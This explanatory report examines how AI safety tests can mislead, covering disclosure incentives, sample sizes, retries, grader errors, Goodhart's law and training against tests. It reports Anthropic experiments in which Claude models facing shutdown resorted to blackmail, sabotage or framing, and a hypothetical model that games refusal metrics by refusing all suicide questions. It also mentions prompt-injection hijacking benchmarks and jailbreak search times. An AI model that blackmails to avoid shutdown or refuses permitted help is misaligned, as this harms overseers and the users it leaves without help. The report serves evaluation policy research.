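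Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from *preventive measures*, such as locking up dangerous drugs or screening new staff, which make crimes rarer without making them easier to detect. Fines for detected crimes do encourage prevention, and a penalty for detected failures likewise gives an AI developer a reason to build a safer system. But the developer weakens this incentive if it searches less. In the search-effort example, if the developer detects half of all serious flaws, lowering the chance of a flaw by one percentage point saves it $350,000, and a higher T would increase that saving. If it cuts its search until it detects only 10% of flaws, the saving falls to $230,000.

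In 1991, the US Sentencing Commission tried to solve the monitoring problem with guidelines that reduced fines for companies that had good compliance programmes, reported their own crimes or cooperated with investigators. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reductions were too small to outweigh the greater risk of punishment, particularly for large companies whose managers were involved. Crimes by publicly held companies lasted about as long after the guidelines as before, which suggests that companies were not catching them sooner. This evidence is indirect, because many other things affect how long a crime lasts. Coffee (2022) notes that critics of corporate criminal liability still argue that harsh penalties reduce monitoring.

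Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend partly on whether the company had monitored properly, and Pfaff and Sanchirico later proposed tying fines to how much a company searches. Either approach requires courts or regulators to judge how much searching is enough. But Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly defined duty to monitor would produce some monitoring, whereas the traditional rule may produce none.

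### When companies must publish what they find

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing even without a fine, because bad results drive customers away. Similarly, a country that reports a disease outbreak can face trade bans. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes, paradoxically, that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if the law requires disclosure.

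In a model where disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a seller that publishes nothing is hiding a bad result, because testing costs nothing and the seller had no other reason to stay silent. The seller therefore does best to test and publish. If sellers must disclose any results they have, a law-abiding seller that publishes nothing cannot have tested. Buyers then treat its product as average, so it can avoid testing without arousing suspicion.

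*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies the more realistic case in which testing costs money and some companies can test more cheaply than others. Buyers cannot tell whether a company that publishes no results has tested. Under voluntary disclosure, companies publish good results and hide bad ones, and more companies test than under compulsory disclosure.

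For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A company earns $16 million if buyers know the product is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they consider it average. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests earns $10 million on average and one that doesn't earns $9 million, so a test is worth $1 million. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that some silent companies are hiding bad results, so suppose a silent company earns only $7 million. A company that tests then earns $16 million if the product is safe and, by staying silent, $7 million if it is dangerous. That averages $11.5 million, $4.5 million more than it would earn without testing. If the test costs $3 million, the company will run it only if it is allowed to hide the result.

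Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers bad results as well as good ones, but companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, so buyers then get more good results. This advantage matters less to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, because bad results are the ones that would change the decision. However, companies in the model cannot repair their products. If they could, private testing would do more good than the model implies, because a company might fix a flaw without publishing it.

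The disclosure rule makes no difference in their model if companies must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, and companies want to know it so that they can set the right price. This matches the full-liability case in the table and has the same weakness, which is that the company may be unable to pay.

A government could also require companies both to test and to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell point out that compulsory disclosure would have no drawback if the government could control the testing perfectly. But regulators rarely know enough to specify every useful test. US rules required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and to test whether a mattress resisted fire for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke was toxic. Manufacturers could choose whether to do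 any further testing.

### If buyers and regulators assume the worst

According to a classic argument, companies cannot profit for long from silence about safety, because sensible buyers will take it as bad news. If ten sellers know their products' safety scores, which run from 1 to 10, and all stay silent, buyers assume each product has the average score of 5.5. Sellers with scores of 6 or more therefore reveal them. The average among the silent sellers drops to 3, so those with 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring seller is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI, developers would want to test thoroughly and publish the results, because buyers would treat an untested system as dangerous.

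Unravelling requires buyers to know that sellers have results, and sellers to have a way to prove them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model it stops early, because buyers can't tell a silent company with bad results from one that never tested. Harbaugh and To's list of other standard explanations for why buyers don't always treat silence as bad news includes that publishing may be costly and that the audience may not understand what silence implies. Sellers fail to disclose everything often enough that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the reasons as one of the subject's main theoretical questions.

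These conditions often don't hold for AI. An outsider can rarely tell whether a developer ran no tests for a certain danger, ran a few easy ones, or ran many and kept the results private. Buyers must also care about the harm, but a company choosing a customer-service chatbot has little reason to pay less for one that might help a stranger make a weapon. Regulators, insurers or courts therefore have to supply most of the scepticism about harms to third parties.

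Punishing companies for hiding bad news can also make silence look better. Marinovic and Varas (2016, *No news is good news*) studied companies that investors can sue for failing to disclose unfavourable information. The threat of a lawsuit makes it more likely that a silent company has nothing bad to report, so companies with good news have less reason to publish it. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to inform investors. But a regulator relying on such law could not also treat every silence as bad news.

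A regulator can demand more than a buyer can, because it can refuse permission until it sees evidence. Suppose the regulator in the search-effort example imposes the $50 million of delay and safeguards on any developer that has not tested. A developer that tests thoroughly, with an 80% detection probability, can expect to pay $12 million for flaws it finds and $1.2 million for flaws it misses. Even with the cost of the tests, it would probably save money by testing. If the rule penalised only detected flaws, the developer could skip testing and expect to pay $6 million.

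But a regulator that assumes the worst of untested systems must also be able to distinguish a good search from a poor one. If it accepts any test, the developer can choose one with a detection probability of 10% and reduce its expected cost to $6.9 million, compared with $13.2 million for the thorough search. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that sellers who choose their own tests will probably favour simple pass/fail ones, and that a higher certification standard can leave the market better informed.

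## How the number, choice and repetition of tests change the result

Suppose a rule allows a company to release an AI system if fewer than 5% of test prompts produce a failure. One system has a true failure rate of 3% and another has 8%. The rule should pass the first and stop the second, but the result also depends on how many prompts the company runs, which prompts it picks and how often it repeats the test.

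### The number of prompts

With 20 prompts, one failure is a 5% failure rate, so a system passes only if it never fails. If the prompts are a random sample and the failures are independent, the 8% system has a 0.92^20 chance of passing, about 19%, and the 3% system has a 0.97^20 chance, about 54%. With 200 prompts a system can fail up to nine times and still pass, and with 1,000 it can fail up to 49 times. The table gives the chance of passing for each system and number of prompts, calculated from the binomial distribution. It also includes, for comparison, a count threshold that passes any system with fewer than ten failures.

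| Prompts | Under 5% fail: 3% system | Under 5% fail: 8% system | Fewer than ten failures: 3% system | Fewer than ten failures: 8% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.4% | 18.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 3.7% | 91.9% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 0.008% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Under the failure-rate threshold, a small test makes the unsafe system more likely to pass and the safe one more likely to fail. Under the count threshold, both systems are most likely to pass with 20 prompts, where ten failures are almost impossible, and nearly certain to fail with 1,000. The two thresholds are equal at 200 prompts only because 5% of 200 is ten.

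A developer usually doesn't know its system's true failure rate before testing. If it thinks 3% and 8% are equally likely, its chance of passing the failure-rate threshold is 37% with 20 prompts, 48% with 200 and 50% with 1,000. This threshold therefore gives the developer a mild reason to run a larger test if it gets only one try, whereas a count threshold gives it a strong reason to run a smaller one.

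In a small test, adding one prompt can also sharply change a system's chance of passing. With 21 prompts instead of 20, one failure is a rate of 4.8% and no longer disqualifies the system, so the 8% system's chance of passing rises from 19% to 49%. A minimum of 1,000 questions, like the one in the Chinese standard, makes the result depend much less on luck. Small samples also weaken comparisons between systems, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work that warns about wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

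### Repeating the test and stopping early

Letting the company try again with fresh prompts whenever it fails weakens the test most when the test is small. With 20 prompts per try, the 8% system has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.811^5) of passing at least once in five tries. The chance falls to about 17% with 200 prompts per try and about 0.04% with 1,000.

Allowing retries also makes the developer that is unsure about its system switch from preferring the large test to preferring the small one. Five tries at a 20-prompt test give it an 81% chance of passing at least once, compared with 50% for a single 1,000-prompt test, and use at most a tenth as many prompts.

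In principle, a regulator could correct for repeated tries by requiring the company to combine the results. Five tries at 20 prompts use 100 prompts, so the 8% system would need fewer than five failures in 100 to pass, which would happen only 9% of the time. But the regulator can combine the results only if it knows about every try. A company also has good reason to test again after repairing a flaw, and results from before the repair don't describe the new version. Small changes that make little difference to safety are harder to deal with. A company that tests five nearly identical versions and releases the one that passed has in effect taken the test five times.

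Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the company plans up to 100 prompts in batches of 20, checks the combined failure rate after each batch, and stops as soon as the rate is below 5%. The 8% system now passes 31% of the time, compared with 9% if the company always finishes the 100 prompts. The figure it publishes, such as one failure in 40 prompts, is correct but misleading, because the company would have kept testing if the second batch had gone worse. To address this problem, medical researchers who check a trial's results before it ends set the checks in advance and require stronger evidence at the early ones. A failure-rate threshold could do the same, for example by requiring no failures in the first 60 prompts for an early pass.

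### Adding easy prompts

Suppose a system fails 30% of a set of 100 hard prompts. It has no realistic chance of passing a 5% limit on those alone. The company then adds 900 easy prompts, of which the system fails 1%. The expected number of failures is 30 on the hard prompts and 9 on the easy ones, or 3.9% of all 1,000. The system now passes about 97% of the time.

Adding any prompt that the system fails less than 5% of the time moves the expected failure rate towards a pass. In this example, about 625 easy prompts lower it to 5%. A failure-rate threshold can therefore reward a company for running more tests if the added tests are easier. A count threshold doesn't have this weakness, because easy prompts can only add to the 30 failures the company already expects.

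The larger test is more precise, but it measures an average over a mixture of prompts that the company chose. A regulator could require a system to stay under 5% on each category of prompt separately. The company could no longer hide the hard prompts among the easy ones, unless it also drew up the categories. But separate limits give a safe system more chances to fail by bad luck. With ten categories of 200 prompts each, a system with a true failure rate of 3% in every category passes all ten only 43% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each category, it passes all ten 99.6% of the time, so separate limits require a much larger test if safe systems are to pass reliably.

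Grok 4.20's failure rates differ enough between tests that the mix of tests would change its overall rate. The model card that xAI published in April 2026 lists a violation rate of 0.00 on plain harmful requests in chat. The requests came from an internal set of several thousand prompts in six languages, and a separate model graded the answers. When xAI added jailbreaks, the rates were between 0.00 and 0.02. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious agent tasks, the rate was 0.30 without any jailbreak. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.33.

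Grok 4.20 would pass a 5% limit on the chat tests and fail it on both agent tests. If xAI had combined, say, 3,000 chat prompts with 400 agent tasks from AgentHarm, the overall rate would have been about 3.5%. xAI reported the results separately, so readers can see the difference. Its own limit of 1 in 20, still in force at the time, applied to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, not to either of these sets. The card gives no rate for those questions, only the statement that an input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests of this kind.

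Even two tests of similar behaviour gave different results. Besides the fixed set of chat requests, xAI ran an automated audit in which another program built scenarios that pressured the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in chat at a rate of 0.14 in the audit and 0.00 on the fixed set. Neither figure is wrong, but a company that had to meet a 5% limit would prefer to submit the result from the fixed set.

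Companies also have good reasons to make tests harder. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around cases its existing models had handled badly, because scores on the older sets had become too high to show progress. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. A fixed limit of 5% would discourage companies from replacing easy tests with harder ones, since they could then exceed the limit even if their models had not become any worse.

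A hard test can also favour one model over another. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its earlier models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacker models had written to target the earlier ones. The earlier models did worse, which OpenAI says was expected given how it made the prompts. Like the older attacks in CAISI's hijacking experiment, these prompts are little evidence of how well the newest model would resist attacks tailored to it.

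### Several tries at each prompt

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester must also decide how many answers to collect and how to count them. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment could seem better just because the researchers followed its patients for less time.

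In one published study, a team reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established attack on 31%. For its own attack, the team collected 392 answers to each request and judged the most promising one, but for the established attack it judged a single answer. If a request has only a 1% chance of success per answer, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

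Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by giving 160 unaltered requests to the small open model Llama 2-7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the grader counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks achieve little more than repeating the request does.

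Two systems that fail equally often when each prompt is asked once can also have very different failure rates when prompts are repeated. For example, one system might always fail on 20 prompts out of 100 and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Both have a failure rate of 20% with one answer per prompt. With 49 answers per prompt, the first still fails on 20% of the prompts, but the second fails at least once on practically all of them, which makes it much more dangerous if a user keeps repeating a prompt.

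*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five open models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
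| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models would meet a 5% limit with one answer per request, but none would with 10,000. The models' ranking also changed. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 tries. An automated grader judged all the answers, and with 10,000 per request, even a rare grading error could make a model appear to fail a request it had handled safely, so the failure rates for many answers may be somewhat too high.

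The right number of answers to test per question depends on whom the rule is supposed to protect against. Someone with an innocent question will usually ask it once, while someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking until one answer is useful. One test in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers the second case by counting the model as successful against an attacker with n attempts only if it withstands all n. If a rule says "5%" without giving the number of attempts, the company can choose whether to count failures over one attempt or many.

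Testers can rarely make success rates from different studies comparable after the tests are done. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define these rates ambiguously, and that nobody can recalculate them on a common basis unless the testers kept very detailed records. The existing records weren't good enough for the comparison Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to make, so they had to run new experiments.

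### Deciding what counts as a failure

Suppose the company gives the 8% system a full test of 1,000 prompts, but its grader misses half of the real failures. The observed failure rate is then about 4%, and the system passes about 93% of the time. With an accurate grader, it would pass less than once in 10,000 tests. Adding more prompts would make a pass more likely, because the grader would still miss half of the failures.

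A grader can also mistake acceptable answers for failures. If it wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable answers from the system with a 3% failure rate, the observed failure rate is about 5.9%, and this safe system passes a test of 1,000 prompts only about 10% of the time. A company that wants to pass therefore has a good reason to check its grader for false alarms, but not for missed failures.

Reclassifying flagged answers is risky even when each decision is fair. If a grader flags 55 of 1,000 answers and staff find that 10 of them are harmless, reclassifying those 10 lowers the failure rate from 5.5% to 4.5%, and the system passes. But nobody has checked the other 945 answers, which may contain 10 failures that the grader missed. If so, correcting both kinds of mistake would have left the rate at 5.5%. A fairer procedure would have reviewers also check a random sample of the passes, preferably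 without knowing how the grader scored each answer.

Whether an answer counts as a failure is often a matter of judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A model that answered all ten could have a failure rate from 10% to 80%, depending on how the grader treated the borderline cases. The same test also counted questions about tips for using adult dating apps as harmful. xAI made this kind of choice when it decided to excuse obvious role-play in its honesty test. A company that makes such a choice after seeing the scores can pick the grading rule that lets its model pass.

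### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test with no failures can still help predict later ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. A query with a 1% chance of producing one and a query with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably both pass a single try, but the first is much more likely to fail if it is repeated.

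They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 in n queries reaches or exceeds. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as floods, −ln Q(n) should shrink by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst 1 in 100 queries have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is about two thirds. Applying it twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 4.6% for the worst 1 in 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst 1 in 100,000.

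The researchers tested the method on several Anthropic models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous query, the method's estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries and not only the worst ones. Low estimates are more worrying than high ones because a developer may release the model based on them.

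Most of the experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because calculating it takes little compute, though a smaller experiment with freely written answers gave similar results. The forecasts also assume that the test queries resemble those in real use. If a company tests only easy queries, the method forecasts only what will happen with many more easy queries. Attackers also adapt to a model, and Jones and colleagues did not study how this affects the accuracy of their forecasts. Still, the method makes it harder for a company to benefit from a small test, because a small test without failures can now produce a forecast of failures in real use.

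Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer answers than ordinary testing needs. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If the original was 1,000 times less likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If a model with that failure rate were tested in the ordinary way, 500 answers would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

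The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company would have to run it or give someone else access. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability that a request causes a failure by several orders of magnitude. A tester who measures one wording precisely may therefore learn little about another, although they could predict the average over new requests by testing a varied set.

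### Measuring the effort needed to find a failure

Testers can report how long they took to find a failure instead of how many they found. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past the first system's safeguards that worked for many different harmful requests. On the second system, this took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a similarly general way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

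If a rule depended only on whether an expert had found a failure of this kind, both systems would pass a five-minute test and both would presumably fail a test of several days. Only the second would pass a one-hour test. The time taken to find a failure is more informative than whether one was found. Using that time also means the company gains nothing by cutting the search short, because an hour without a failure supports only a claim about that hour.

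The time still depends on which subject the experts test. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that chose its best-defended subject for the test would appear 30 times more secure. The time also depends on what the experts already know. In the 10-minute case they used a publicly known weakness, but in the 7-hour case they had to find one. A short time doesn't necessarily mean a large risk, because the institute measured whether the systems complied, not whether the answers were accurate or useful to a novice.

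The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies and the red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI has also begun to publish figures for its own testing effort. In its card for GPT-5.6, it states that it spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for general safeguard failures. Such figures help put failure counts in context, although nobody has worked out how many computing hours equal one hour of a skilled person's time.

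### When weak tests delay a warning

Weak testing can also leave regulators unaware that a system has crossed a capability threshold, even if nobody is trying to influence the result. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) simulated this with a mathematical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. The model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and systems become one point more dangerous at each step. Evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and their estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The tests never find a danger that isn't there, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

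If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that they miss everything between the threshold and the system's actual level y is

exp(−k × (y − 5)).

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to k values of about 2 and 0.5. The sensitive tests detected the crossing half a step late on average, and the weak ones 1.5 steps late. With the weak tests, evaluators also had a just under 10% chance of never noticing the crossing, even when the danger reached 10, which matches exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. The estimate of danger eventually settles about 1/k below the truth, so it is half a point too low with the sensitive tests and two points too low with the weak ones.

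The results were much worse when the tests for severe dangers were poor. Bova and colleagues reduced test sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators had no money to develop tests for more dangerous systems. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 40% for the weaker set and was about 10% for the stronger one. When they moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, the chance was over 80% for both. Putting nearly all the effort into severe dangers also caused problems, because evaluators noticed the crossing about one step later than with even coverage and had little warning that it was near. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests close to the current level of danger and tests well above it.

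They also simulated competition between developers. At first the developers invest heavily in new tests, and the estimates are good. As the pressure to release grows, they cut that investment, but the earlier tests keep the estimates accurate for a while. The systems then outgrow the tests, the estimates fall far behind, and evaluators are very unlikely to detect that a system has crossed the threshold. The researchers think this pattern could be especially dangerous because early success may convince people that they understand the risks well. They add that developers facing a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

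These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations. Real dangers don't fall on a single scale, and real tests raise false alarms. The direction of the error is more believable than its size, because if evaluators report the worst thing they have found, searching less can only lower the estimate.

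## What happens when developers train against the test

When an AI system fails a safety test, the developer usually repairs the failures and tests again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For a language model, the repair is often more training. The developer produces good answers to the prompts that drew bad ones and trains the model to respond that way. The failure rate on those prompts then falls, but the model may have learned either something general about safety or little beyond the tested cases.

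### One round of testing and training

In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 10,000 possible requests and a chatbot mishandles 800 of them, a true failure rate of 8%. The developer tests a random 200 requests and finds 16 failures, so the chatbot exceeds a 5% limit on failures. The developer trains it until it handles all 16 correctly, then reruns the same 200 requests and observes a failure rate of zero.

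The training may also have helped with requests that nobody tested. If it fixed a quarter of the 784 untested failures, 588 remain, or 6% of the 9,800 untested requests. The chatbot is safer, but much less so than the drop from 8% to zero suggests. It would have only about a 23% chance of passing a test on 200 new requests.

| Untested failures that the training repaired | Failure rate on the same 200 requests | Average failure rate on 200 new requests |
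|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| A quarter | 0% | 6% |
| Nine tenths | 0% | 0.8% |

The retest gives the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish a thorough repair from a superficial one. It does confirm that the developer repaired the known failures, and it can show whether they return in a later version. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this use. When OpenAI finds a kind of failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and runs them on later models. But once a developer has trained on a set of questions, the failure rate on that set no longer estimates the true rate.

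### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In each, optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal it stands for. Here the proxy is the observed failure rate and the goal is a safe system.

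In the *regressional* variant, a developer that selects for a low failure rate also selects for luck. Say it trains ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 6%, tests each on a different 200 prompts, and releases the one with the best result. That version will have about 7 failures on average, a rate of 3.6%, and will probably pass a 5% limit. On new prompts, it would fail 6% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can show how much to discount a lucky result. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this variant. A regulator can deal with the problem by testing the chosen version again on new prompts.

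The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Among chatbots that fail on 5% to 20% of harmful prompts, those with lower failure rates may well have better judgement. But a developer might get from 5% to almost zero by making its chatbot refuse any message that mentions a weapon or a password. The failure rate would fall while the chatbot's judgement got worse. *Embedded Agency* warns that this variant is harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change abruptly.

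In the *causal* variant, the developer changes something that usually accompanies safety but doesn't produce it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants and says that, in this one, changing one of two correlated things may not affect the other. For example, safe answers to risky questions often include a warning. If the developer trains its model to add warnings, an automated grader may start to pass answers that still contain dangerous instructions. The Indian newspaper Business Standard mentions this grading error in an article on AI safety tests.

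The *adversarial* variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. A developer might obtain the regulator's 200 prompts and install a filter that blocks them, which would reduce the observed failure rate to zero without changing the model. This is the only one of the four examples that requires bad faith, so a regulator that looked only for cheating would miss the other three.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimising a measure can be either useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If extreme gaps are common enough, optimising the measure can make the true outcome worse. A model that has learned to pass a test for reasons unrelated to safety would be one such extreme case, and a developer that searches hard for the lowest possible failure rate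 is more likely to end up with such a model.

### Anthropic's experiments

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on cases that resembled a test with training on quite different material. The test put Anthropic's Claude models into fictional dilemmas in which they could reach a goal by unethical means. In one, a model facing shutdown discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. The training comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

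The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then used responses in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training data, it fell to about 1%.

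But training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Anthropic had trained one of its commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

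The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Claude drafted the answers and then revised them to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. This training also reduced misbehaviour on the original test to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did best on the separate audit. Without the revision, the rate on the original test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

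The models trained on test-like dilemmas with ethical reasoning and the model trained to give advice would all have met a 5% limit on the original test, but only the advice training clearly improved behaviour elsewhere. The advice training would not have cost the developer more, since it needed less data. But the developer needed the separate audit to find out which method was better, and a rule based only on the original test would give it no reason to run one.

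The same work is also evidence that fixing the failures found in a test can make a system safer. The blackmail results led Anthropic to investigate its earlier safety training, which was almost entirely chat and hardly covered models using tools on their own. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the material was not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the tested cases is sensible when a problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

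These experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't fully explain why some kinds of training carry over better than others. Earlier training seems to matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final safety training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. A fix that works broadly in one model may therefore work only narrowly in another.

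### Refusal rates as a target

A refusal rate is easy to improve, because a model can refuse everything. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Its main example of a misleading score, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a refusal test, but it would leave a person in crisis without support or a referral to human help, which Anthropic counts as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would enable harm.

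Anthropic therefore recommends *paired measures*, which count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The Chinese standard also counts both and sets a limit on refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking its grants, lists measuring only one of these errors as a common mistake.

A rule that merges the two figures into a single score, instead of setting a limit on each, lets a developer make up for one kind of error by reducing the other. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of this kind, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. In an invented example with two thirds of the weight on those refusals, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, for a score of 91.7%. After more training, it refuses 99% of the harmful requests but answers only 80% of the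 harmless ones. Its score rises to 92.7%, even though it now refuses four times as many harmless requests. That may be a good trade if the harmful requests are about nerve agents.

Paired measures don't stop a developer from training on both sets of questions. They also work best where the right response is clear. Artificial Analysis limits its first index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects such as bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. Even when a model should answer, a count of refusals doesn't show whether its answer was good. A reply to a suicidal user could contain no refusal and no dangerous instructions and still be cold or useless.

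Both measures can also miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless even though the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and that the tested model fail if any answer is inappropriate. A developer that trained only on single questions could lower its failure rate without reducing this risk.

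### Held-out and refreshed questions

The simplest protection against training on the test is to *hold out* some questions, or keep them out of training. The developer in the first example could train on the failures from 100 of its 200 requests and retest on the other 100. If the training fixed a quarter of the failures on requests it didn't cover, the retest would show a failure rate of about 6%, though with so few requests, anything from 2 to 10 failures would be unsurprising. The result is fair only if the developer doesn't use it to guide further training. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until the held-out score looks good, it is again selecting for lucky results, and if it trains on the held-out failures, it needs a new held-out set.

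Held-out questions that resemble the training material can also miss a wider problem. In the Anthropic experiments, the researchers trained on newly generated dilemmas, not on the test itself, so the low rates showed that good behaviour had carried over to similar dilemmas. A different kind of test was needed to show that it had not carried over further. A rule that requires held-out questions should therefore specify how much they must differ from the training material. That difference is hard to define, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what the developer trained on.

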